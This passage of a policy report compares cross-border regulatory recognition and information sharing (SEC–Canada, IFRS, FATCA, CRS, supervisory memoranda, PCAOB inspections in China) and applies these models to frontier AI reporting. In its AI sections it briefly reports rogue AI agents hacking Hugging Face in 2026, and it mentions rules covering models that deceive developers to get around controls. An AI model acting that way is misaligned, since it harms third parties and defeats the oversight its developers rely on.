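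The SEC tried again to extend the idea in 2008, announcing work on mutual recognition with the European Commission in February, Canada in May and Australia in August. The financial crisis reached its height that autumn and probably hindered the work. In its 2025 release, the SEC listed these initiatives as options it had "previously considered" and named the Canadian system as the one it currently applies to securities disclosure. The Canadian system has stayed small. In fiscal year 2023, 146 companies filed its annual report form, against 967 on Form 20-F, the standard form for other foreign companies.

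### A shared accounting standard

The SEC eventually dropped reconciliation for a much larger group of companies without making separate deals with their governments. In December 2007, it decided to accept accounts prepared under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) without reconciliation to US GAAP. *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (2008) contains the rule, which took effect on 4 March 2008. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body based in London, writes IFRS, which companies in many countries use.

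The SEC accepted only the standards "as issued by" the IASB. Accounting Today's *SEC issues final rules on IFRS reconciliation* reported that this excluded regional versions such as the EU's. The EU adopts each standard into its own law and had left out part of one, giving banks more freedom in accounting for hedges against interest-rate changes. A company must state in its notes that its accounts comply with the IASB's version, and its auditor must give an opinion on that statement. A European company can comply with both versions if it doesn't use the EU's exception. If it does, it must still reconcile its accounts, because the SEC treats any altered version as a national accounting system.

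If the SEC had accepted local versions of IFRS, each government could have changed the disclosures American investors received by amending its own law, and the SEC would have had to study every amendment. The SEC accepted only a single text, which left that work to companies and their auditors.

The rule also achieved much of what Breeden had wanted for Canada. Canadian public companies generally moved to the international standards in 2011, and those that did no longer had to reconcile. A common standard had removed a requirement that remained after twenty years of experience with the bilateral system.

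In December 2008, the European Commission made the matching decision that US GAAP would count as equivalent to the EU's version of the international standards from January 2009. American companies with securities on European markets could therefore keep reporting under US GAAP. The two decisions had similar practical effects, but the SEC accepted a common standard that neither side had written, while the Commission accepted US GAAP, a national standard.

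### Did investors lose anything?

Research from before the change gave some reason to worry about losing the reconciliations. In *Trading Volume Reaction to the Earnings Reconciliation from IAS to U.S. GAAP*, Chen and Sami (2008) studied foreign companies that used the international standards and filed reconciliations with the SEC. Companies with larger adjustments to earnings had more unusual trading volume in their shares around the filing date, which suggests that some investors read the reconciliations and acted on them.

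In *Does Eliminating the Form 20-F Reconciliation from IFRS to U.S. GAAP Have Capital Market Consequences?*, Kim, Li and Li (2012) looked for signs that investors in the affected companies had become less well informed afterwards. They found no evidence that the shares had become harder to trade or that traders with private information had gained an advantage. They also found no significant effects on the companies' cost of equity or on the accuracy of analysts' forecasts.

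The two findings are compatible. Investors may have used the reconciliation while it was available and managed without it later, helped by analysts and by years of work to bring the two sets of standards closer together. The second result is harder to interpret because the first full year without reconciliations was also the year of the financial crisis, which affected every measure the researchers used. Still, if the reconciliation had been essential, removing it should have had some detectable effect.

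### Accepting a document without judging the regime

The SEC compared Canadian and U.S. securities rules and concluded that Canadian documents would be "fully adequate for the protection of U.S. investors". It has monitored the system since. It could accept accounts prepared under the international accounting standards without reaching any conclusion about securities regulation in the company's home country, because the figures had the same meaning wherever the company was based and an auditor had checked them against the same standards.

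For requirements other than accounts, the SEC has relied on the assumption that most foreign private issuers would face meaningful regulation at home and trade mainly on foreign markets. It therefore excuses them from quarterly reports, its rules on shareholder votes and much else. The SEC studied many foreign systems in the 1960s, but a company does not have to come from a country whose rules the SEC has approved to qualify for these exemptions.

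The assumption has become less accurate. In 2003, the companies that filed Form 20-F were most often incorporated and run in Canada or the United Kingdom, according to Pinsent Masons' *SEC proposals suggest forthcoming changes for the foreign private issuer regime*. By 2023, the most common place of incorporation was the Cayman Islands and the most common headquarters was mainland China. Almost 55 percent of the companies did at least 99 percent of their share trading in the United States. The SEC was making allowances for home-country rules, but it found that some home countries rely on its rules for foreign issuers as the main regulation of these companies.

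In June 2025, the SEC asked for comments on tightening the definition of a foreign private issuer. One option would limit the status to companies from countries whose regulation the SEC has examined and found robust. The SEC acknowledged that its staff have limited expertise in foreign law, would need cooperation from foreign authorities, and would have to keep checking for changes. It also said that withdrawing approval later could be "highly disruptive" for companies. Another option was more mutual recognition, modeled on the SEC's arrangement with Canada. The SEC could tailor each agreement to the country, but negotiating them one at a time would be slow.

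The comment period closed in September 2025, and the SEC had not finished its review by mid-2026. Pinsent Masons reports that the SEC largely left foreign private issuers out of a large package of disclosure reforms because the review was unfinished. The Canadian system is not under review, but *Concept Release* (2025), a bulletin from the Canadian law firm Davies, warns of "collateral damage". Canadian companies must be foreign private issuers to use the system, so a narrower definition of that term could exclude some of them.

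The accounting decision has become less secure too. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in Paris on 10 September 2025 that the agency might review it if the IASB does not get "full, stable funding", as Thomson Reuters' *SEC may reconsider foreign companies' use of global accounting standards in US* reported. In 2007, the SEC had cited the board's governance and its ability to keep operating independently as important reasons for trusting its standards. Atkins worried that a newer sister board, which writes sustainability standards, might draw money away from the IASB. The IFRS Foundation, the parent of both boards, replied that it funds them separately and was working on a long-term funding plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies' Accounting Flexibility*. In March 2026, the chair of the foundation's trustees asked the European Parliament for more money. Bloomberg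 Law's *EU Urged to Boost Funding for Global Accounting Standard-Setter* (2026) reported that a budget squeeze was forcing the foundation to scale back.

### Does AI reporting have a shared standard?

Frontier AI reporting has nothing comparable yet. The EU's Code of Practice is an instrument of EU law, and state legislatures wrote the American requirements. The OECD has a voluntary reporting template that belongs to neither side, but companies answer it by describing their practices in their own words, so an auditor could not use it to certify a result the way an accountant certifies a profit figure.

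The harder problem is measurement. Accounting standards specify how a company calculates its profit. The AI laws require a developer to assess whether its model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, but they leave much of the choice of tests and alarm thresholds to the developer. Two developers can therefore comply fully and still publish findings that readers cannot compare. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks, and that duty would cover a common method of measurement once an international standard included one.

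Until then, the Canadian system is the closer model. The AI Office and an American state would each have to examine the other's regime before relying on its documents, and each could use a cover form to ask for whatever was missing. This would be easier for the AI Office than for California. Canadian and American prospectuses are both public, but European model reports are confidential, so California could not simply add a cover form and publish them. The AI Office could accept a developer's published Californian report and ask for the confidential details in a supplement. California could still punish false statements in the published report, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

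## Can a company report once and let governments share the report?

Under the Canadian system, a company still files its document with two regulators. In tax reporting, a bank reports an account only once, to its own government, which sends the information to the country where the account holder may owe tax. This arrangement grew out of the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which the US Congress passed in 2010 to find money that American taxpayers kept in foreign banks.

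### How FATCA works

The United States cannot inspect a bank in Belgium, so it uses a tax on the bank's American income to get it to report. FATCA requires whoever pays interest, dividends and certain other income from the United States to withhold 30 percent if the recipient is a foreign bank that does not cooperate. To avoid this, a bank must register with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, and agree to report accounts that belong to US taxpayers or to foreign entities in which US taxpayers own a substantial share.

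Congress originally wanted banks to report directly to the IRS, but local law prevented many of them from doing so. International Tax Review's *US signs FATCA intergovernmental agreements with Chile and Finland* (2014) reported that the US Treasury unveiled a set of agreements between governments in July 2012 to address this. Thomson Reuters' *Despite spending nearly $380 million, IRS's FATCA compliance efforts falter* describes two models. Under Model 1, a bank reports to its own government, which automatically sends the information to the IRS. Under Model 2, the bank reports directly to the IRS, and its government supplies further details on request.

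Suppose a woman born in Boston has lived in Brussels since infancy and keeps $80,000 in a Belgian bank. She is a US citizen by birth, and the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. Under Belgium's Model 1 agreement, the bank must look for signs of US citizenship, such as an American birthplace, and ask for her US taxpayer number. Each year the bank reports her name, address, account number and balance to the Belgian finance ministry, which forwards them to the IRS.

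The United States then treats the bank's compliance with Belgian law as compliance with FATCA, which is recognition, and exempts the bank from the 30 percent withholding. According to Clearstream, a Luxembourg company that holds securities for banks, the agreements also give banks later deadlines and simpler customer checks, and free them from closing the accounts of Americans who refuse to consent to reporting.

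Enforcement is slower than under the swap orders, where the US agencies can act at once. If the IRS finds that a bank under a Model 1 agreement is seriously failing in its duties, it notifies the bank's tax authority, which applies its own law. The United States can treat the bank as uncooperative only if the problem lasts more than 18 months.

Roughly 110 jurisdictions have agreements, most of them Model 1. The US Treasury's *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act* lists the model and date of each. The United States sends less information than it receives, even under the Model 1 agreements that are reciprocal. Under those, it reports certain interest and dividends that the partner country's residents earn on American accounts, but not the account balances. Under the other agreements, it sends nothing automatically.

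### What the IRS did with the reports

When Congress passed FATCA, its tax forecasters expected the law to raise $8.7 billion over ten years, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS's FATCA enforcement fell short, TIGTA says* (2022). Tax Notes, a tax policy publication, reported that actual revenue through 2020 fell far short of that forecast and that the law had placed a considerable burden on banks around the world.

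One cause was that banks' reports left out taxpayer identification numbers or included invalid ones, so the IRS could not match the reports with taxpayers' own returns. TIGTA, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, found this problem in a 2018 audit. Many people like the woman in Brussels have never had a US taxpayer number, so even a bank that did everything else correctly could send a report that the IRS could not easily use. By the time of the audit, the IRS had spent nearly $380 million and had taken little or no action on most of the work it had planned.

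A 2026 audit suggests that better data would not have been enough. *Federal Audit*, a summary by the American tax preparation firm Greenback Expat Tax Services, reports that the IRS had spent nearly $683 million on FATCA since 2010 and imposed about $14 million in penalties for failing to file the FATCA form. In one enforcement campaign, the agency confirmed that 241 people had broken the rules and sent them letters, but fined none for not filing. The responsible IRS division had also lost 742 revenue agents to budget cuts in one year.

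The reports may still have been useful. Some Americans presumably declared their accounts because they knew their banks would report them, but penalties do not measure that effect, and it is hard to say how many people did so. The Tax Adviser's *IRS flagged FATCA noncompliance but followed up with few exams, penalties* reports that the inspector general recommended more measures of how well the program works, and the IRS refused.

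### The multilateral version

Other governments soon wanted the same information about their own taxpayers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, worked with the G20 to develop the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which countries agreed on in 2014. Banks identify customers who are tax residents of another country and report their balances and income to the local tax authority. That authority sends the information to the customer's country of residence (*Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS*, 2025).

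Exchanges began in 2017. According to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025), tax authorities in 116 jurisdictions have taken part, and in 2024 they exchanged information on more than 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion. The OECD expects five more jurisdictions to join. Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries' Tax Info Requests* (2026) reported that participating developing countries sent information on 21 million accounts in 2024 and received it on 53 million. Before the reforms, taxpayers failed to report more than 90 percent of offshore financial wealth, according to the EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026).

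The United States has not joined the Common Reporting Standard and relies on its FATCA agreements instead. A Belgian bank therefore has to check its customers twice, once for US taxpayers under FATCA and once for other foreign tax residents under the standard. If a Belgian resident opens an account in Miami, Belgium receives only the information the United States has agreed to send.

The United States does take part in a related system for large multinational companies, which file a single report that breaks down their income, taxes and staff by country.

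| Arrangement | What the company reports | Where it files | How other governments get the information | US role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATCA, Model 1 | Accounts of US taxpayers | Its own tax authority | That authority sends it to the IRS automatically | Receives more than it sends |
| FATCA, Model 2 | Accounts of US taxpayers | The IRS | The bank's government supplies further details on request | Receives reports |
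| Common Reporting Standard | Accounts of foreign tax residents | Its own tax authority | That authority sends it to the customer's country of residence | Does not take part |
| Country-by-country reports | A multinational's income, taxes and staff in each country | The parent company's tax authority | That authority sends it to partner countries where the group operates | Takes part through bilateral agreements |

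Under country-by-country reporting, if the parent company's government persistently fails to pass on a group's report, another country where the group operates can require the group to file a copy locally. With this safeguard, the host country can still get the information, although the group loses the benefit of filing once.

All four arrangements require less of the receiving government than substituted compliance does. The IRS needs Belgian banks to collect the prescribed details and the Belgian ministry to send them, but it does not have to decide whether Belgian tax law is comparable to American law. The receiving government still has to process every report, so sharing saves companies work without saving the authorities much.

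### The Belgian challenge

Sharing also creates a legal risk when one government hands the data to another. In Belgium, "accidental Americans" (people who have US citizenship by birth but little other connection to the US) have been fighting such transfers for years.

The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *FATCA* (2025) sets out the history of the dispute. In 2023, the authority found the transfers unlawful and prohibited them. That December, the Market Court, part of the Brussels Court of Appeal, annulled the decision because, according to the news service Agence Europe, the authority had not adequately explained why it disagreed with its own inspectors, who considered the transfers lawful. On 24 April 2025, a differently composed panel of the authority reached the same result. Its decision would have barred the transfers from 26 April 2026 unless Belgium brought the arrangement into line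 with EU law, according to EY's *Belgium*. The Belgian state appealed, and on 4 December 2025 the Market Court referred 13 questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

Belgium's main defense is that it made its agreement before 24 May 2016. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, leaves in force international agreements that member states made before that date, provided they complied with EU law at the time. Mayer Brown's *EU Court of Justice to Examine GDPR Compliance of FATCA-Related Bank Data* (2025) reports that Belgium wants the court to uphold the agreement on this basis.

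The questions, published in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-804/25, Autorité de protection des données* (2026), show why that may not be enough. The Market Court points out that Belgium sends data on all US nationals without first selecting accounts that pose a risk of tax avoidance, and that the agreement sets no limit on how long the data may be kept. It also asks whether one exception for transfers in the public interest can apply if the United States does not guarantee effective reciprocity. The lack of such a guarantee, which may have seemed a diplomatic disappointment in 2014, could therefore become a legal defect.

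As of November 2026, the Court of Justice had not announced a date for a ruling, according to Greenback Expat Tax Services' *FATCA in Europe* (2026). Such cases averaged 16.9 months in 2025. At that pace, the decision would come in about May 2027, although a case with 13 questions may take longer. French and Dutch courts have let transfers continue in the meantime, and European banks still report.

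EU governments are trying to strengthen the legal basis through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Several asked for language on tax exchanges, so the Council of the EU added a recital (an explanatory passage) in a June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The version the Council agreed in October confirms that repeated transfers can rely on the GDPR's public interest exception where necessary, and gives exchanges between tax administrations as an example. It does not mention FATCA, and Parliament has not yet adopted its position.

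An AI incident report would usually contain much less personal data than a bank report, and developers would probably worry more about trade secrets. But if the AI Office routinely forwarded reports to California, both sides would be wise to write down beforehand what they may send, how long the recipient may keep it and what the recipient will provide in return.

### Incident reports

Incident reports seem to be the AI disclosures best suited to this kind of sharing. They mostly describe what happened, and several authorities need to know that quickly. The deadlines and definitions vary, but much of the information would be the same. Model reports seem less suited because they contain a developer's judgments about risk, which different regulators may want in different forms.

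The EU and the United States have already compared their rules for a similar kind of report, on cyberattacks. In March 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the European Commission's digital policy department published a joint assessment. It compared DHS's 2023 recommendations for simplifying US reporting with the NIS 2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced EU-US Initiative to Compare Cyber Incident Reporting Frameworks*. The assessment covered six areas, including definitions and reporting thresholds, deadlines, and the contents of reports.

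The two timelines are fairly close. Both give companies 72 hours for the main report, though NIS 2 also requires an early warning within 24 hours. But the American provisions in the comparison were recommendations rather than binding rules, and the exercise did not commit either side to accept the other's reports.

The United States has had trouble combining even its own reporting requirements. *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*, by the cybersecurity company Bright Defense, notes that a federal council reviewed 52 existing or proposed federal requirements in 2023. One of them, under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), will require companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

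Congress exempted companies from reporting to CISA if they must already give "substantially similar" information to another federal agency within a substantially similar time. The exception applies only if CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a working way to share the reports. It resembles a Model 1 agreement between two agencies of one government. Illinois, by contrast, does not insist on receiving the report when it accepts a federal AI rule.

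CIRCIA's exception does not cover reports to foreign or state authorities, so a report to a European regulator would not count. The exception is also not yet in use. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, sent a draft to the White House on 1 October 2026, and was still waiting for a decision on 10 November. The draft is not public, but National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* still listed overlap with other reporting regimes as an issue companies might raise with the White House.

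The EU has focused on forms and filing points. A group of national authorities adopted common templates for NIS 2 reports on 26 May 2026, and the Commission is due to make them mandatory, according to *The NIS 2 Directive*, a private website that follows the law. The Commission has also proposed a single entry point for reporting cyber and data incidents. Member states wanted more freedom, and Pisonero reports in *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* that a June compromise would have let each set up its own entry point as long as the systems could work together. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

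An AI version of the American exception would also need similar report contents, similar deadlines, and an agreement with a working channel for sharing reports. If a developer reported an incident to the AI Office, California could treat its own duty as met once the AI Office had forwarded the report, and could require a direct filing if the report did not arrive in time. Timely arrival matters more for AI than for tax, because a bank balance is still useful months later, while a warning about a dangerous model may not be.

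### Two possible templates

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. They cover what happened and when, the type and severity of the harm, who suffered it, and the AI system involved, including its purpose and data. Governments can adopt the common criteria and add their own. The Commission said in September 2025 that it had sought to align its draft guidance on serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems with the framework, but those systems fall under a different part of the AI Act from frontier models.

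The framework would make a reasonable first page for a shared report, but it was designed for all kinds of AI and focuses on harm. Frontier AI rules also cover some events that may hurt nobody at first. California's rules include certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, and the EU's Code of Practice includes the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A shared form would need extra fields for these events. Authorities would also need a common reference number for each incident to tell whether two reports described the same event. The IRS's trouble with taxpayer numbers suggests that the numbering system is worth settling before the first report arrives.

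The other candidate is the OECD's voluntary reporting template, a questionnaire from February 2025 on how companies apply the Hiroshima Process code of conduct. The G7 countries began the Hiroshima Process in 2023, and it produced this voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. The template's seven sections cover risk assessment, risk management and security, transparency, governance and incident handling, labeling of AI-generated content, safety research, and wider benefits to society. The OECD's first analysis, in September 2025, covered 20 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

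These companies have therefore already answered one set of questions for an international body, and the answers are public. But the questions cover a company's general practices, not particular incidents or the performance of particular models. A regulator could accept the answers as background for the governance part of a frontier AI framework, provided the developer also made them binding, for example by including them in the framework that California requires it to follow.

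## What must regulators be able to learn from each other?

A shared incident form would give several authorities the same first account of an event, but each would then have its own questions. In 2026, rogue AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. The European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A financial regulator in the Commission's position could also have asked the companies' home regulator, if the two regulators had a supervisory memorandum.

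### What a supervisory memorandum contains

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021) between the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the European Central Bank (ECB) is a useful example because nearly all of its text is public. It covers large European banks that the ECB supervises directly and that register with the SEC to deal in security-based swaps.

If ECB supervisors find that a bank in Frankfurt has poor controls over the swaps it sells to American clients, the SEC should hear about it without having to ask. The ECB intends to update the SEC at least once a year on significant weaknesses and the fixes it has requested, to report serious events promptly, and to give notice of sanctions before announcing them, where practicable. It also tells the SEC when it publishes a change to its own rules, even in draft, that could materially affect the bank. The CFTC gets similar information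 from the dealers themselves. The SEC offers less in return, saying only that it will try to tell the ECB about events that could harm the bank.

If the SEC wants more information, it writes to a named contact, stating what it wants, why, under which laws and by when. The ECB can refuse if answering would break the law, take disproportionate effort or conflict with a public interest that it is legally required to consider. The SEC can also inspect the bank's European offices in consultation with the ECB, and it can still demand records directly from the bank.

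The SEC may use the ECB's confidential information to supervise the bank and to bring enforcement cases, including public ones. To use it in a criminal prosecution, the SEC must normally notify the ECB first and wait 14 days for an objection. It must give access only to staff who need the information for their work, use any legal exemptions it has when someone demands disclosure, and promptly report any leak.

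Passing the information to anyone else generally requires the ECB's written consent. Consent is not needed for a short list of agencies, such as the Federal Reserve, which must promise to keep the information confidential and not to use it in enforcement proceedings. The CFTC is on the list, but on tighter terms, because its secrecy rules had not been found to match the EU's. The ECB was therefore willing to let some American agencies see more than others. The question of how much each agency may see would also arise in AI, where three states and a federal testing center might all want the same file.

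None of this has legal force. According to BaFin's *Memoranda of Understanding*, the German regulator's agreements with foreign authorities also create no legally enforceable rights. Regulators keep to such arrangements mostly because each side expects to need the other again. The SEC gave its partners a further reason to cooperate by making relief for their banks depend on the memorandum.

### The German memorandum

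The memorandum that the SEC requires must specifically cover cooperation on substituted compliance. The SEC and BaFin already had a broad arrangement from 2007 covering visits to firms, requests for help and the use of confidential information, according to the abstract of *SEC and BaFin sign regulatory cooperation arrangement*. They still signed a new memorandum on 18 December 2020, four days before the SEC issued its German order. Similarly, the SEC signed memoranda with the French, British and Swiss authorities on the day it issued each order, and with the Spanish authorities the day before, according to its *Jurisdiction-Specific Applications, Orders and Memoranda of Understanding* (2024). The memorandum seems to have been the last step in each deal, although work on it must have started much earlier.

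A German dealer can use the order only while the memorandum remains in force, and the SEC makes the dealer responsible for checking that it does. A bank that follows every rule could therefore still lose its relief because of a dispute between two authorities. The SEC and the ECB reduced this risk in their own memorandum. Either can withdraw by giving notice, but it has 30 days to reverse the decision, and cooperation then continues for nine months.

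BaFin also could not promise the SEC all the information it wanted. BaFin shares the supervision of large German banks with the ECB and needs the ECB's consent to pass on some of the information. In the 2020 memorandum, it therefore promised its "best efforts" to help the SEC obtain that information promptly. The SEC accepted this while the order did not cover capital and margin. When BaFin applied in August 2021 to add them, the SEC wanted a commitment from the ECB itself. The SEC and the ECB signed a memorandum four days later, their first according to an SEC press release (2021). The SEC now requires both memoranda to be in place before a German dealer can use the order.

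The AI Office would face a similar problem in California, where the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports but the Attorney General enforces the law, so a promise from one would not bind the other.

The CFTC signs memoranda with foreign regulators but does not insist on them. Its *Memoranda of Understanding* lists one with French authorities on the supervision of firms, dated October 2023, eight months before the order for French and German dealers. The German entry dates from 2016 and concerns clearing organizations, which stand between the two sides of a trade. Not insisting on a memorandum makes firms less dependent on relations between governments. But a regulator with weaker promises from its foreign counterpart has to get more information from the firms, which may help explain why the order requires so many notices from dealers.

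### One memorandum for many regulators

Securities regulators also share an agreement, the multilateral memorandum of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). More than a hundred regulators have signed it since 2002, and each can ask any other for help with an investigation. A stronger version from 2016 requires signatories to have further powers, such as the power to obtain auditors' working papers.

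The SEC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021) with Spain's securities regulator (CNMV) and central bank (Banco de España) shows why the IOSCO text did not replace agreements between pairs of regulators. The IOSCO text covers enforcement investigations, but the SEC also wanted regular information about firms that had done nothing wrong. Spanish law required reciprocity before the authorities could share confidential information. The central bank planned to rely on exceptions such as the GDPR's public interest clause to share personal data, and that clause is now part of the Belgian dispute over tax data.

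A common text would still save AI authorities a lot of negotiation. It would take 15 bilateral memoranda to link the AI Office, the British and American testing bodies and the agencies of three states, even with one agency per state. A single multilateral memorandum would take six signatures, and pairs that needed more could add terms of their own.

### When China refused inspections

A memorandum does little if the home government does not want to cooperate. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, wherever they work. Its inspectors read the working papers behind an audit to judge whether the auditor checked enough. China refused to allow full inspections, citing sovereignty and the danger that the papers contained state secrets. In May 2013, the board signed a memorandum with Chinese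 authorities on obtaining documents for investigations. The memorandum did not provide for regular inspections, and the board later complained that even cooperation on investigations was inadequate.

Congress then made the consequences of refusing more severe. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020, the SEC had to ban trading in a company's shares if the board had been unable to fully inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021, the board formally found that it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, which put roughly 200 companies at risk of losing their American listings.

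The two sides signed a new agreement on 26 August 2022. The board alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and its staff would see complete working papers and interview the auditors. Inspectors could read but not copy certain sensitive details, such as personal data. The inspectors spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, and on 15 December the board withdrew its finding. The threat remained, however, because Congress shortened the period from three years to two later that month.

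The inspections also revealed problems that no exchange of letters between regulators would have uncovered. In May 2023, the board reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had examined, at KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. These were the first full inspections in China, and the board had chosen the audits partly for their risk, so the rate is a poor guide to Chinese audits in general.

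The EU used legal decisions to govern the same board's access to audit papers. Under its audit directive, member states can let their authorities send auditors' working papers to a foreign authority only if the Commission has found that authority adequate, which depends partly on how well it protects professional secrets. The Commission first made this finding for the American board and the SEC in September 2010, and renewed it in 2013, 2016 and 2022. National authorities also needed a working arrangement with the board. The first three decisions had expiry dates, so the Commission had to look again at how the Americans were using their access.

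American AI regulators could not easily copy the pressure that worked on China, which was the threat of a trading ban that could have cut Chinese companies off from American investors. If a host regulator withdraws recognition, the developer only faces the nuisance of filing twice again. A host AI regulator should therefore settle its access to information before it grants recognition, as the SEC does.

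### What can AI authorities share now?

The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information, such as the full model reports the AI Office receives, with foreign regulators, but only under an arrangement that protects its confidentiality. The Commission appears to have no such published arrangement with an American authority.

The AI Office's most obvious federal counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of the Commerce Department and tests models, but it is not a regulator. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A foreign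 authority therefore cannot read the framework to learn what companies give the government under it or how the government protects what it receives.

It also cannot be sure who would read a document it sent to CAISSI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The ECB shared information with the SEC for supervision and limited access to staff who needed it. CAISSI would find it hard to promise the same limit while its staff answer informally to people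 outside the center.

The British and American testing bodies have worked together most closely. They signed a memorandum in April 2024 on developing tests and exchanging information about risks, and later that year they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The developers gave them access voluntarily. The UK has a similar partnership with Canada. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced a new version in October, under which the two institutes will share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier models, explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, and work on technical standards. The announcement's summary of these aims does not mention company documents.

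An international network of AI institutes, which began in November 2024 with ten members including the European Commission, focuses on testing methods and joint exercises. In the American states, the law allows incident reports themselves to be shared, but provides for sharing them with other American authorities. California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. It does not mention foreign governments.

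| Link | What it covers | Can confidential company documents pass through it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office and CAISSI | Scientific dialogue, agreed in 2024, on benchmarks and risks | Apparently not; methods only |
| AI Office and state agencies | No published arrangement | Apparently not |
| UK AI Security Institute and CAISSI | Testing methods, risks and joint tests | Only with the developer's agreement |
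| UK and Canadian institutes | Risks, capabilities, testing practice and standards | Not among the announced aims |
| International network of institutes | Testing methods and joint exercises | Apparently not; methods only |
| California and the federal government | Incident reports | Yes, at the state's discretion |

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found the same weakness more widely when they assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and cross-border exchange of risk information was among the clearest gaps. Public information may understate what security agencies tell each other, but a regulator that has to justify recognition in public could hardly rely on secret channels.

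The EU is seeking a wider agreement. According to Uuk, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has said that AI incidents are often international and that it is pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN. A global pact could take years, but two regulators could sign a memorandum on incidents much sooner.

### Are risk reports too sensitive to share?

A developer could object that an unredacted model report is more dangerous than a bank's records. The report may describe where a model's safeguards fail, how the model could aid an attack and how the company protects the weights. Each authority that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. A developer may also worry that a government will pass its trade secrets to a local competitor.

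However, OpenAI already sends information across the Atlantic, from California to Brussels, when it files a model report with the AI Office. If the AI Office forwarded the report to Sacramento, it would be returning it to the state where OpenAI wrote it. This answers the objection to sending information across borders better than the objection to making more copies, because a state emergency agency may be less able to protect the document than either the company or the AI Office.

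A regulator also seldom needs the full text of a report. If California relied on a European report, it would mainly need to know whether the AI Office had received a complete report, whether the Office had found a breach, and what the developer had agreed to fix. The ECB gives the SEC this kind of information about banks without routinely handing over its files. In the rare cases when a summary is not enough, California could send an official to read the report at the AI Office without taking a copy, as American inspectors did with some of the Chinese audit papers.

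Requiring a developer's consent before regulators share its information would protect secrets best, and this worked for the joint tests of 2024. But a developer under suspicion has the least reason to consent, so regulators also need a way to share without it. A memorandum could instead require the authorities to notify the developer and let it request the removal of details such as working attack methods.

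Public records laws are a more awkward problem. SB 53 exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries that developers file with the state from disclosure under California's public records law. That exemption may not cover a European model report sent from Brussels. The SEC could promise the ECB that it would use any available legal exemptions, but California may have to create one first.

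## What happens when recognition becomes a bargaining tool?

Regulators usually end recognition because the foreign rules have changed or the home regulator has stopped cooperating. In June 2019, the European Commission let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges expire to press Switzerland into a wider treaty with the EU, although it had found no fault with the Swiss rules. The Commission could do this because EU law gives it broad discretion over whether to recognize other countries' financial rules as equivalent.

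### How the Commission makes an equivalence decision

The European Commission can recognize foreign financial rules as equivalent only where an article in a particular EU financial law allows it to, and each article sets its own criteria and effects. For example, one article lets EU firms trade shares on a foreign exchange, while another lets them use a foreign clearing house. The Commission's 2019 policy statement, *Equivalence in the area of financial services*, counted about 40 such provisions in 17 laws. The Commission had used them to make more than 280 decisions covering more than 30 countries.

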